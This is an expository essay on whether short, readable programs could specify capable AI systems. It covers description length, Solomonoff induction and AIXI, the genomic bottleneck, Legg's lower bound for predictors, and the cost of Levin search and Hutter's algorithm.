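# Searching for short, readable programs that specify capable AI systems

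## What is being searched for: learners, policies and world models as programs

Program search, also called program synthesis, is the automatic construction of programs that pass a given test. A computer generates candidate programs, runs them and scores them, and a person can then read the best one as ordinary code. Today's most capable AI systems come from gradient training, which adjusts the numerical parameters (the weights) of a neural network in many small steps. Gradient training has been far more successful than program search, but it produces a file of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation of what the system does. Researchers who look for short, readable programs want to know whether a search over code could reach comparable competence with a feasible amount of computation.

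### Script, corpus and weights

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows what goes into gradient training and what comes out. *nanoGPT*, a code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reproduces a small version with about 300 lines of code to define the network and about 300 to train it. Training on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, takes about four days on eight graphics processors and produces a file of 124 million weights. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.6 billion weights.

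Karpathy's later project nanochat, a small chatbot, has about 8,000 lines of code, 561 million weights and 24 gigabytes of training text, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models. If a line averages forty characters and a weight takes two bytes, the code is roughly a third of a megabyte and the weights are a little over a gigabyte. The training text is about twenty times larger than the weights.

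A specification is a text that fixes a system's behaviour, given a particular interpreter and inputs. A training script alone does not specify the finished model, because the model's behaviour also depends on the training data. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) presents a 200-line program that trains a tiny GPT on about 32,000 first names. He notes that replacing the names with city names or short poems produces a model that generates those instead, with the rest of the code unchanged. His earlier essay *Software 2.0* (2017) treats the dataset and network architecture together as the source code, and compares the weights to the compiled binary.

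Someone who wants to rebuild the system can use the training script and its documents, but also needs the random-number generator's seed, because the weights start out as random numbers and the script shuffles the documents. Someone who only wants to reproduce the finished model's behaviour needs the weights and the short routine that applies them, which determine that behaviour completely but explain almost nothing about it.

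### Description length and its constant

A program is a finite text that an interpreter carries out. In theory the text is a string of zeros and ones and the interpreter is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In practice the text may be Python and the interpreter cPython, the standard software for executing it. The description length of an object is the number of bits it takes to write the object down in a fixed language. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest such description. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), gives the usual definition, which for a string x and a universal machine U comes to

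K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x }

where |q| is the length of the program q in bits and U has to halt once it has printed x. A million zeros have a very low K, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million. Most strings resemble the coin tosses: there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

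No algorithm computes K for every string. A shorter program that has run for a year may still print x, and there is no general way to find out whether it will. Finding a program for x therefore gives an upper bound on K(x), but usually no proof that nothing shorter exists. K also doesn't account for run time, although a variant by Leonid Levin, the basis of Levin search, does include it.

The definition depends on the choice of U, but only up to a constant. As Legg explains, one universal machine can simulate another with a program of fixed length. If an interpreter for language A, written in language B, takes c bits, then adding those bits to the front of any A program makes it run in B. So K(x) in B is at most K(x) in A plus c, with the same c for every x. The same argument works in the other direction, with its own constant. Theorists ignore such constants because x can grow without limit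 while c stays fixed.

These constants are too large to ignore when programs are short. *llm.c*, Karpathy's version of GPT-2 training in C, doesn't need PyTorch (a library for neural networks) or cPython, which he puts at 245 and 107 megabytes. A programmer could write a far smaller Python interpreter than cPython, so 107 megabytes is a loose upper bound on the constant between C and Python. But even a 100-kilobyte interpreter would be more than ten times the size of the 200-line *microgpt*. For an object whose shortest description is ten gigabytes, 107 megabytes would be only about one per cent of that length.

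A cruder way to exploit the constant is to invent a language in which one symbol means "play chess at master strength". A master-strength chess program is then one symbol long, but only because the interpreter contains all the code for playing chess. A claim that some competent program is short therefore means little until its author names the language, and it means more if the language existed before the task did.

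The minimum description length principle uses the same accounting to choose between explanations of data. It favours the explanation with the smallest total when one adds the bits for the rule to the bits for everything the rule gets wrong. (Legg mentions it as a computable approximation to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out.)

Suppose 1,024 numbered items each carry a label, 0 or 1. A lookup table that lists the labels in order takes 1,024 bits. The rule "1 if the number divides by 3, otherwise 0" takes 40 bits in the chosen language and is right for all but eight items. Ten bits can identify any one of the 1,024 items, so listing the eight exceptions takes 80 bits, and stating how many there are takes ten more. The total is 130 bits, much less than the table. The rule and its exceptions would still be shorter than the table with 97 exceptions,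 but not with 98. A more detailed rule that is 50 bits longer and correctly labels three of the eight exceptions would increase the total, because it saves only 30 bits.

Without the division instruction, the same rule takes 240 bits. With 1,024 items, the total rises to 330 bits, which is still shorter than the table. With 64 items and a single exception, the address and the count take six bits each, so the total is 52 bits with the division instruction and 252 without it, compared with 64 for the table. On small problems, the choice of language can therefore decide which explanation of the same labels counts as simpler.

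### Learners, code policies and code world models

A learner is a program that turns data or experience into competence. *microgpt* and the training script for GPT-2 are both learners. A learner's length doesn't include the data it learns from, and Legg's treatment of prediction makes precise how much information that leaves out. In his definition, a predictor has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it always predicts the next symbol correctly. A short program that looks for a repeating block can learn any sequence that consists of one block repeated forever. If the block is a million random bits, the sequence has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but the program doesn't need to be any longer because it gets those bits from the data.

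A learner's line count also leaves out its run time and the libraries it uses. Karpathy's 200-line program takes about a minute on his laptop, while the 600-line *nanoGPT* takes four days on eight processors. The shorter program imports nothing from outside Python itself and handles one number at a time, which makes it very slow. *nanoGPT* relies on PyTorch. The simple reference version in *llm.c*, which uses neither PyTorch nor Python, is about 1,000 lines of C. All three train a GPT with essentially the same algorithm, so line counts can differ by a factor of five even when the idea is the same.

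A code policy is a program that maps observations to actions without calling a neural network. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees runs a very small one. We count only the policy's own code here, not whatever produced the observations. For example, a driving policy that begins "if the obstacle is nearer than ten metres" needs a device that finds obstacles and measures distances, and that device may well contain a neural network.

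A program's length also doesn't show how the policy was obtained. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025), a survey of methods that combine networks with code, describes two systems, PIRL and VIPER, that first train a neural network to do the task and then search for a program that imitates it. The finished program contains no network, and its length doesn't reflect how much experience the network needed. A third system, PROPEL, adds a network's output to a program's output while it learns, and a policy in that mixed form is not a code policy.

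A code world model takes the current state of an environment and an action, and returns the next state. The rules of chess, written as code, are a good example. Given a position and a legal move, they return the exact new position, but they don't specify which move to choose. Playing also requires a goal and a planner, a program that tries sequences of moves inside the model and picks one. The model may be only a page or two long while the planner runs for hours. The model's length doesn't reflect that computation, or the work of choosing how to represent the state. Chess already has a suitable representation in its eight rows of eight squares, but a programmer modelling a kitchen or a stock market has no such ready-made description.

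These differences limit what we can infer about one kind of program from finding another. A 200-line learner is not evidence that a 200-line policy exists for the same task, because the policy's text would have to include whatever the learner gets from data. An exact world model is little help to a player who has only a tenth of a second to plan each move.

### How the two methods proceed

Gradient training starts from a network with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. In each step of *microgpt*, the network takes one name and assigns a probability to every possible next character, and the program computes the loss from the probabilities given to the correct ones. The program then works backwards through the calculation, using the chain rule to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Karpathy's miniature example is L = a × b +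 a with a = 2 and b = 3. The slope for a is 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004, and lowering a lowers L. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all 4,192 weights, and the script adjusts each weight slightly. Over 1,000 steps the loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37, which means the geometric average of the probability given to the correct character rises from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11.

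Program search has no gradient to follow, since changing one character of a program can turn a correct answer into a crash. It needs a language for writing candidate programs, a proposer that generates them, an evaluator that runs and scores them, and a stopping rule. NEAR, a method that Chaudhuri describes in detail, illustrates these parts with a problem from animal research, which is to decide from video measurements when two laboratory mice are "sniffing".

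NEAR uses a domain-specific language, meaning that its designers chose the building blocks for one kind of task. For the mice, it includes functions that pick out distances and accelerations, as well as an if-then-else construction. The proposer begins with a blank and fills it in by applying one grammar rule at a time. Each rule carries a penalty, and the evaluator adds the penalties of the rules in a finished program to the share of examples that the program labels wrongly. This resembles minimum description length, although the penalties are not measured in bits. The search stops when it has a complete program and estimates that no unfinished candidate could lead to a lower total.

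Other searches have the same parts but a different proposer. Genetic programming keeps a pool of programs and produces new ones by mutating and recombining them. FunSearch, a system for mathematical discovery, has a large language model write the new candidates. Bad programs vastly outnumber good ones, a difficulty that Chaudhuri notes for random sampling and that every proposer faces.

The two methods overlap. NEAR uses gradient descent to fit the numerical constants inside each program it considers. *Software 2.0* describes training a network as a search too, limited to a continuous region of program space where gradients exist. The term "program search" is more useful when it refers only to generating discrete candidates and testing them.

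### Compact, symbolic and readable

A program is compact if it takes few bits, symbolic if it consists of discrete instructions that each have a definite meaning in the language, and human-readable if a person who knows the language can tell from the text what the program will do. Any of these properties can occur without the others. The trained weights of *microgpt* are compact, at less than 17 kilobytes if each takes four bytes, but they are 4,192 decimal numbers, neither symbolic nor readable. The machine code of a web browser is symbolic, but it is enormous and hardly anybody could read it. A 400-page manual for call centre staff is readable, but it is neither short nor written in instructions that a computer can execute. A language model could act on the manual, but the length of the system would then have to include the model's billions of weights.

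The program that NEAR found for the mice has all three properties. It fits on three lines and contains nine fitted constants. Chaudhuri reports an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent neural network. In his English paraphrase, the mice are sniffing if the distance between them is small, or otherwise if the difference between their accelerations is small.

Reading even this much code takes some arithmetic. If each function multiplies a measurement by one constant and adds another, and a positive result means yes, then the program applies the acceleration rule when the distance is above about 12.8 units. Below that, it outputs "sniff" only when the distance is under about 8.5. Between 8.5 and 12.8, it outputs no whatever the accelerations are, which the English paraphrase leaves out.

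## Whether a short program for competent behaviour exists

NEAR's three-line program can label sniffing in mice because the task depends on only two or three measurements. Nobody has produced a comparably short program that holds a conversation or runs a household, so the arguments over whether one exists are indirect. Some arguments derive an upper bound from a text of known length that already yields competence when run on some interpreter. Others prove a lower bound on the number of bits in any program with a certain ability. A bound on learners may not apply to policies or world models, and none of these bounds shows how hard the program would be to find.

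### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff published a method of prediction in 1964 that fits on one line. To predict how a string x continues, Solomonoff induction takes every program p whose output begins with x and adds up their weights:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. A program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of the weight, so the shortest programs that fit the data contribute most to the prediction.

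Suppose that a program of 1,000 bits generates the sequence. That program always stays in the sum, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−1000), however long x becomes. The product of the probabilities that the method gave to each symbol as it arrived is at least M(x), so it never falls below 2^(−1000) either. Each time the method gives the correct symbol a probability below one half, the product falls by more than half, so this can happen at most 1,000 times in the whole infinite sequence.

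Nobody can compute M exactly, for the same reason that no algorithm computes K for every string.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, uses the same weights to choose actions. With actions a, observations o, rewards r and a last step m, its choice at step k is

a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) Σ 2^(−|q|)

The innermost sum covers every program q that would respond to the actions a₁ … a_m with exactly the given observations and rewards. The alternating "max" and "Σ" stand for the agent's later choices and the environment's possible responses. AIXI therefore picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments.

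Both equations describe learners and contain no facts about our world. They show that a very general learner can have a very short definition, but only if computation is unlimited. Hutter's restricted version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and t steps. This makes it computable, but it still needs roughly t × 2^l steps per action. When l is only 300, 2^l exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

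In the comments on Squark's forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design*, one participant claimed that the best general agent would take a few hundred lines of C. Squark answered that AIXItl matches a human brain only if it is allowed to run slower by a factor of 2 to the power of the length of a program that emulates a brain. A commenter disputed that figure but agreed that the factor was large.

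### What the genome bounds

Natural selection produced competent animals using finite physical resources, and we can measure the length of their genomes. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits, so the sequence fits into roughly 775 megabytes.

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) compares the size of the genome with that of the brain's wiring diagram. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ in total. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ bits, or about 37, so the full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome has ample room to list them.

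Zador concludes that a mammal's genome can contain only rules for wiring a brain, and he calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. Such rules can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size, though the resulting network is probably not interesting. His more ambitious example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game.

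The genome's rules specify a learner and part of a policy. Deer mice dig the burrows typical of their own species even when another species raises them. Rat pups form a neural map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that the mapping machinery is innate, but the contents of each map come from the place they explore. Zador's main thesis is that most animal behaviour is innate, so he is not arguing that a short general-purpose learner explains it.

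The genome needs an interpreter too. A fertilised egg already contains working machinery for reading DNA, and a child then needs a womb and years of exposure to objects, people and speech. Leaving out the egg may matter less, because genes encode most of its proteins and the rest is chemistry, whose basic laws are short to state but extremely slow to simulate. The experience is harder to dismiss, because a person's vocabulary and the faces of their relatives are not in the genome. On the other hand, the same 775 megabytes also specify the liver and the immune system, so the part that matters for intelligence could be much smaller. The figure is an upper bound on the information that evolution stored in the genome, but it doesn't bound the length of an adult's policy.

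Squark's post suggests that evolution may have reached human intelligence only through extraordinary luck. The program would then be hard to find, but it would still exist. As a commenter pointed out, development repeatedly turns a few tens of thousands of genes and their cellular support into a thinking brain.

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and a colleague later tested whether artificial networks can pass through a similar bottleneck (*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, 2024). They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, and the small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

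In each round of training, the large network practises its task, the small network learns to approximate the improved weights, and the large network starts the next round from that approximation. The researchers then measured how well the large network performed with the weights generated from the "genome", before any further practice.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Performance before further practice |
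|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct, against 98% with ordinary training |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct, against 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained network |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | not given | 4.9-fold | close to the trained network |

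For the digits, 322-fold compression leaves 1,973 numbers, or about eight kilobytes at four bytes each. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had captured more than the typical sizes of the weights. These results are good evidence that some competent classifiers and policies have descriptions far shorter than their weight files. But the description is itself a neural network produced by gradient training, and its 1,973 numbers are no easier to read than other weights.

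*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey, describes a variant of the scheme in which the small network encodes a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the method to a network that gains modules as it learns a series of tasks. With direct training, the most recent modules had markedly less compressible connections than the earlier ones, while the generated connections stayed equally simple across modules. Directly trained weights were also harder to compress for one family of tasks than for another, at every module size, so success in compressing a network for one problem is a poor guide to how far a network for another will compress.

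### Code, data and a random seed

Anyone who has trained a network also has an upper bound on its description length. If the same code, data and random seed always produce the same weights, then

K(weights) ≤ |code| + |data| + |seed| + c

where c is the usual constant for the interpreter. In practice, parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the rounding differences can change the weights slightly. A second run would normally still give a network of about the same ability.

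For a language model, this bound is valid but weak. nanochat's training text is about twenty times larger than its gigabyte of weights, so writing out the weights gives a much shorter description. Pruning might shorten it further. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that a standard technique removes 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. If that held for nanochat, the remaining weights would take 112 megabytes at two bytes each, and recording their positions would take about 33 megabytes more.

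The bound becomes much more informative when a program can generate the training data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for Go, chess and shogi, learned from games against itself, so the rules of Go, the training code and a seed determine all of its Go data, apart from the rounding differences. These would probably fit in a program no longer than nanochat's code, not counting libraries. Running it would take heavy use of thousands of specialised processors and would produce a superhuman player. So there is almost certainly a short program that ends up playing Go extremely well. It isn't a code policy, because it builds a neural network and then consults it to play.

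Nobody knows how to do the same for conversation. The rules of Go determine which games are possible and who wins them, but no comparable rules determine what people have written about medicine or their neighbours.

### Legg's lower bound for learners

Legg proved that very general learners can't be very short unless one gives up something else, such as computability. His theorem concerns predictors, which are programs that take any finite string of zeros and ones, guess the next symbol, and always halt. The aim is a predictor that learns every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity at most n, which are the sequences that some program of n bits or fewer can generate.

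The proof begins by building an infinite sequence in which a given predictor p gets every symbol wrong. The first symbol is the opposite of what p guesses when given the empty string, and each later symbol is the opposite of what p guesses when given all the symbols so far. If p starts by guessing 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a pattern that is obvious to a person.

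The program that generates this sequence consists of p and a short wrapper that feeds p its input and flips its output. The wrapper has the same length, c bits, for every predictor. Write ω for the sequence. Then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity at most n. It never learns ω, so ω can't be one of them, and K(ω) must be greater than n. Combining the two inequalities gives

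K(p) > n − c

The argument also applies to a predictor that makes random choices, because the wrapper can estimate which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one. The predictor then does no better than coin tossing. The argument still holds if one measures complexity by running time as well as length, because flipping a bit takes almost no time.

Legg also shows that a predictor of nearly this minimum length exists. Let h be the number of programs of n bits or fewer that generate infinite sequences. The predictor stores h. After seeing k symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 symbols. It then picks the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data and predicts that program's next symbol.

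Once k is large enough, only the h programs that never stop printing can produce that much output, and enough data distinguishes the finitely many sequences they generate. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs in all, so h fits into n + 1 bits, with about 2 log₂(n + 1) more to mark where the number ends. The rest of the predictor has a fixed length, so its total length is n + O(log n). For n = 1,000,000, storing h takes about 1,000,041 bits. But nobody can calculate h in general, because that would mean deciding which programs run forever, so the proof shows that the predictor exists without providing a way to write it down.

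### How much the theorem excludes

A million bits is 125 kilobytes. Leaving the constant aside, that is the minimum length for a predictor that learns every sequence a 125-kilobyte program can generate. Software engineers routinely work with programs of that length, and nanochat's code is more than twice as long. The theorem rules out a universal predictor that fits on a page, but it doesn't rule out one that a small team could read. The requirement is also far stronger than any practical one, because a useful learner doesn't have to learn every sequence such programs could generate, including the one constructed to defeat it.

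Legg also proves a result that further limits the theorem's practical reach. A single predictor of fixed length can learn every computable sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute for all large enough n. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, keeps those whose output matches the symbols seen, and predicts the next symbol that the first of them outputs. It doesn't need h because the time limit ends every run. Sequences that only long predictors can learn must therefore be impossible to compute in practice, so they are unlikely to matter to an engineer.

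This short predictor is also useless in practice, because with 100 symbols of data it may need about 2²⁰², or 6 × 10⁶⁰, steps to predict the next one. Any short predictor that is fast runs into the original difficulty. The flipping argument produces a sequence that the predictor never learns, even though the sequence has a short program and takes only slightly longer to compute than the predictor's own guesses.

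Legg extends his conclusions to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. The theorem doesn't apply to a code policy for one task or a world model of one environment, because neither has to learn to predict a whole class of sequences. Any single computable sequence has a predictor barely longer than the shortest program that generates the sequence. The predictor counts the symbols so far, runs that program until it produces one more, and outputs that last symbol. A world model can therefore be about as short as the program for the environment it describes, if the environment is computable and someone has found that program.

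For large n, a fixed set of axioms also can't prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Suppose it could prove this for some program p. Another program could then list all proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind and print p. That program needs only the axioms, some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log n bits. For large n this is much shorter than the lower bound of n − c, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible once n is in the order of 1,000 bits, or about 125 bytes. Beyond that point, people could still write a powerful predictor and test it, but they couldn't prove from those axioms that it learns every sequence in the class.

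### Competence as knowledge

A more practical objection is that competence mostly consists of knowing things. A doctor knows thousands of symptoms and drugs, and few of these facts follow from the others. A learner can get such facts from data, but a code policy or world model has to contain them or be able to derive them. The objection is therefore strong against broad policies and world models but much weaker against learners.

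Cyc was the longest attempt to write such knowledge down by hand. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984, and his staff spent decades entering common-sense statements in a logical language. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually contain enough of them to learn most of the rest by reading. When he died in 2023, it held tens of millions of statements and had some commercial uses, but it had not reached that point. Even ten million statements, at fifty bytes each, take up half a gigabyte. Cyc's history supports the view that common sense involves a very large number of facts, but it doesn't show how far a better representation would compress them.

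Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that a human-level system would need billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data, even if its designers used probabilistic programs instead of neural networks. Identifying one node among a billion takes 30 bits, so listing the targets of a billion connections would take 3.75 gigabytes, almost five times the size of the human genome. If human world models are anything like that large and cannot be compressed much, people must learn most of their content after birth. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) similarly predicts that animals under tighter genetic limits should depend more on learning.

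Supporters of short programs can accept all of this and still claim that the learner is short. In the forum post *Goal*, Mayer wants to find fixed algorithms that infer a world model, so that only the model changes as the system learns. The designers would write the algorithms, and the system would learn the model's contents from the world. Whether anyone could read a world model of that size is a separate dispute.

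Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain works like this. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an online essay, contrasts the view that evolution built many special mechanisms, which learning mainly adjusts, with the view that most of the brain's abilities come from a general learning algorithm. The second view goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple and largely uniform architecture. Zador, who emphasizes innate structure far more, also notes that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring.

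The appendix *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* to Michael Nielsen's online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* argues that the brain's complicated activity doesn't rule out a simple explanation of intelligence, since natural selection is a simple principle that explains the diversity of living things. The comparison is fair for learning algorithms but doesn't help with policies, because a one-paragraph statement of natural selection isn't enough to derive a giraffe's genome.

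A longer text may help even a system that learns, if the extra bits reduce the experience it needs. Zador points out that one image-question system trained on more than ten million labelled examples, and that a child who asked a question every second would need months to collect as many. Shuvaev and colleagues found mixed evidence on how well stored structure carries over to new tasks. Weights compressed from the digit task slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. When they transferred only the first layer of the photograph network to a task with house numbers, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. On the original photograph task, the compressed weights gave the network a head start but didn't make it learn faster from there.

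### Program length against running time

Noughts and crosses has about 4,500 unfinished positions. A table listing a best move for each takes up a little over two kilobytes, and a move can be looked up immediately. A program that contains only the rules and tries every continuation might take twenty lines, or less than a kilobyte, but it examines about 550,000 positions before the first move. The same method would play perfect chess, and the program would be longer only because the rules are, but it wouldn't finish choosing its first move in the lifetime of the universe. A complete table for chess would need more than 10⁴⁰ entries.

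A commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* raised a cleaner example, ciphers, against measures of intelligence based on short programs. A stream cipher turns a short secret key into a long sequence of bits that looks random. Including a 128-bit key makes a program only 16 bytes longer and lets it predict every bit without a search. A program without the key can find it by trying all 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possibilities, and cryptographers believe that no method is dramatically faster for a good cipher.

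Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity puts length and time on one scale. If t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x and halt, then

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

One additional bit of program length counts as much as one doubling of the running time. For the cipher, storing the key adds 128 bits and searching for it adds up to 128 doublings, so the two programs have about the same total. Another commenter on the post objected that the logarithm makes time almost irrelevant. A search lasting 2¹⁰⁰ years adds only about 160 bits, which is small compared with a program of several kilobytes.

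Animals can't ignore the time that learning takes. Zador compares a species that has 98 per cent of its adult ability at birth with one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. All else being equal, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. Innate abilities take up space in the genome, but they save each animal from learning the same things again. Similarly, one could discard AlphaZero's weights and keep the much shorter training program, but one would then have to repeat the training before the next game.

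For a system that has to reply within a second, the relevant quantity is the length of the shortest program that passes the test within that limit. A fixed time limit also removes the problem of programs that may never halt. If the test is itself a program that always finishes, a computer could in principle run every program of a given length and determine whether any of them passes. The number of programs to run doubles with each additional bit of length.

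## How the cost of unguided search grows with program length

There are bⁿ strings of length n in an alphabet of b symbols. For programs written in bits, b is 2, so there are 2ⁿ programs of n bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of searching them all. Searching all the shorter programs first at most doubles the work for a given n, because together they number slightly fewer than 2ⁿ.

| Program length | Number of programs | Time at a billion programs per second |
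|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 bytes | 1.7 × 10²⁴⁰⁸ | 5 × 10²³⁹¹ years |

A thousand bytes is about 25 lines of Python, an eighth of the length of *microgpt*. A computer a million times faster would extend the search by only 20 bits, or two and a half characters. Most strings of characters aren't valid Python, so the raw count overstates the problem. But even if a better encoding needed only two bits per character, 25 lines would take 2,000 bits, which allows about 10⁶⁰² programs.

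### Levin search

A search can't run its candidates one after another until each finishes, because some never will. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method that avoids this by sharing the computer's time among all programs at once. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the time, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. These fractions add up to at most one if no program is the beginning of another, which a suitable encoding can ensure.

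Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version for an ordinary computer:

1. Set a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Run every program of length l, for l up to log₂ t, for at most t × 2^(−l) steps.
3. Check each output, and stop if one of them solves the problem.
4. Otherwise double t and start again.

Suppose a program p of length l(p) solves the problem in t(p) steps, including the check. The program finishes once the budget reaches 2^l(p) × t(p). Because the budget doubles each time, the last budget is less than twice this amount, and all the budgets add up to less than twice the last one. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4 × 2^l(p) × t(p) steps. The factor of 4 disappears if the programs actually run in parallel, which gives the usual bound of 2^l(p) × t(p).

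For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the budget has to reach about 1.05 billion steps. The budget doubles each round and first passes that level at 2³⁰, by which point the search has taken about 2.1 billion steps in total. A 30-bit program with the same running time would take about a thousand times longer to find.

Levin search works when a computer can check answers quickly, as in factoring a large number, where multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. The slowdown factor 2^l(p) is the same however large the number is. If a fast 500-bit factoring program exists, Levin search is at most 2⁵⁰⁰ times slower than that program, even if nobody knows the program. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, call this slowdown factor "astronomically large" and treat learning from past problems as a way to shrink it.

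The logarithm of the bound is l(p) + log₂ t(p), the sum that defines Levin's complexity Kt. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* notes that this makes Kt computable, unlike K, because one can run the search and see when it stops.

In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) asked whether the exponential dependence on program length could be made polynomial, so that the factor would grow like l² or l³. Suppose a logic puzzle has 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a solution that is easy to check. A program of little more than 1,000 bits can print the solution in about 1,000 steps. A universal search taking l² × t steps, where t is the program's running time, would therefore solve the puzzle in about a billion steps, while trying every combination would take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The same would hold for every problem whose answers are quick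 to check, so P would equal NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

### Hutter's fastest and shortest algorithm

Levin search pays the factor 2^l(p) on every step of the successful program because it keeps running all the others alongside it. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removes that factor by searching through proofs. The user supplies a formal specification of the function to compute, such as a slow program that is known to be correct. Three processes then run at the same time:

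- The first, with 10 per cent of the computing time, lists all possible proofs. It looks for any that show that some program p matches the specification and takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x.
- The second, also with 10 per cent, calculates these time limits for the actual input and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- The third, with the remaining 80 per cent, runs the current best program for 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, and switches whenever a better one turns up.

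For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time(t_p(x)) + c_p

where time(t_p(x)) is the time needed to calculate the limit. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ operations, and a faster known method takes a multiple of n^2.81. If a method that needs only a multiple of n² log n exists, with a proof, his algorithm would be about five times slower than its proven time limit on large enough matrices, without anyone having to discover the method first.

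The difficulty is the size of the constants. Hutter gives d_p as 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)), where l(t_p) is the length of the program that calculates the time limit. The other constant, c_p, is 40 × 2^(l(proof) + 1) times a factor that grows with the square of the proof's length. Even a 1,000-bit proof, which would fit into 125 characters and is very short for a formal proof, makes c_p larger than 10³⁰². Since c_p doesn't depend on the input x, it becomes negligible for large enough inputs, but only when the computation itself takes more than 10³⁰² steps.

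The word "shortest" in the title refers to a consequence that Hutter calls counter-intuitive. His algorithm consists of the specification and a fixed amount of code, so it is among the shortest programs that provably compute the function. For large inputs, it is also nearly as fast as any program with a proven time limit, however long that program is, because it searches for the longer program. A short program can therefore be optimal in this sense and still be useless on every input it will ever be given.

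The algorithm also needs a formal specification, and nobody has one for a good conversation. Hutter says his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

### The share of programs that succeed

A search can stop at the first program that passes the test, so the number of trials it needs depends on how common such programs are. If 2^m of the programs of n bits pass, a random one passes with probability 2^(m−n), and the search takes about 2^(n−m) trials on average. For 100-bit programs, that is about 10³⁰ trials if one program passes and about a billion if 2⁷⁰ do.

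Ventura and Brown, in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, use English words to illustrate how unguided search becomes harder as length grows. Of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings, 1,340 are words in the Scrabble dictionary, so random typing produces a word about once every 13 attempts. Trying the strings in alphabetical order from "aaa" produces "aah" on the eighth attempt. Jorge Luis Borges's fictional Library of Babel holds every possible 410-page book. By their rough estimate, the share of those books made up entirely of real words, in any order, is about 10^(−655,980). The share shrinks exponentially with length because every word has to be real.

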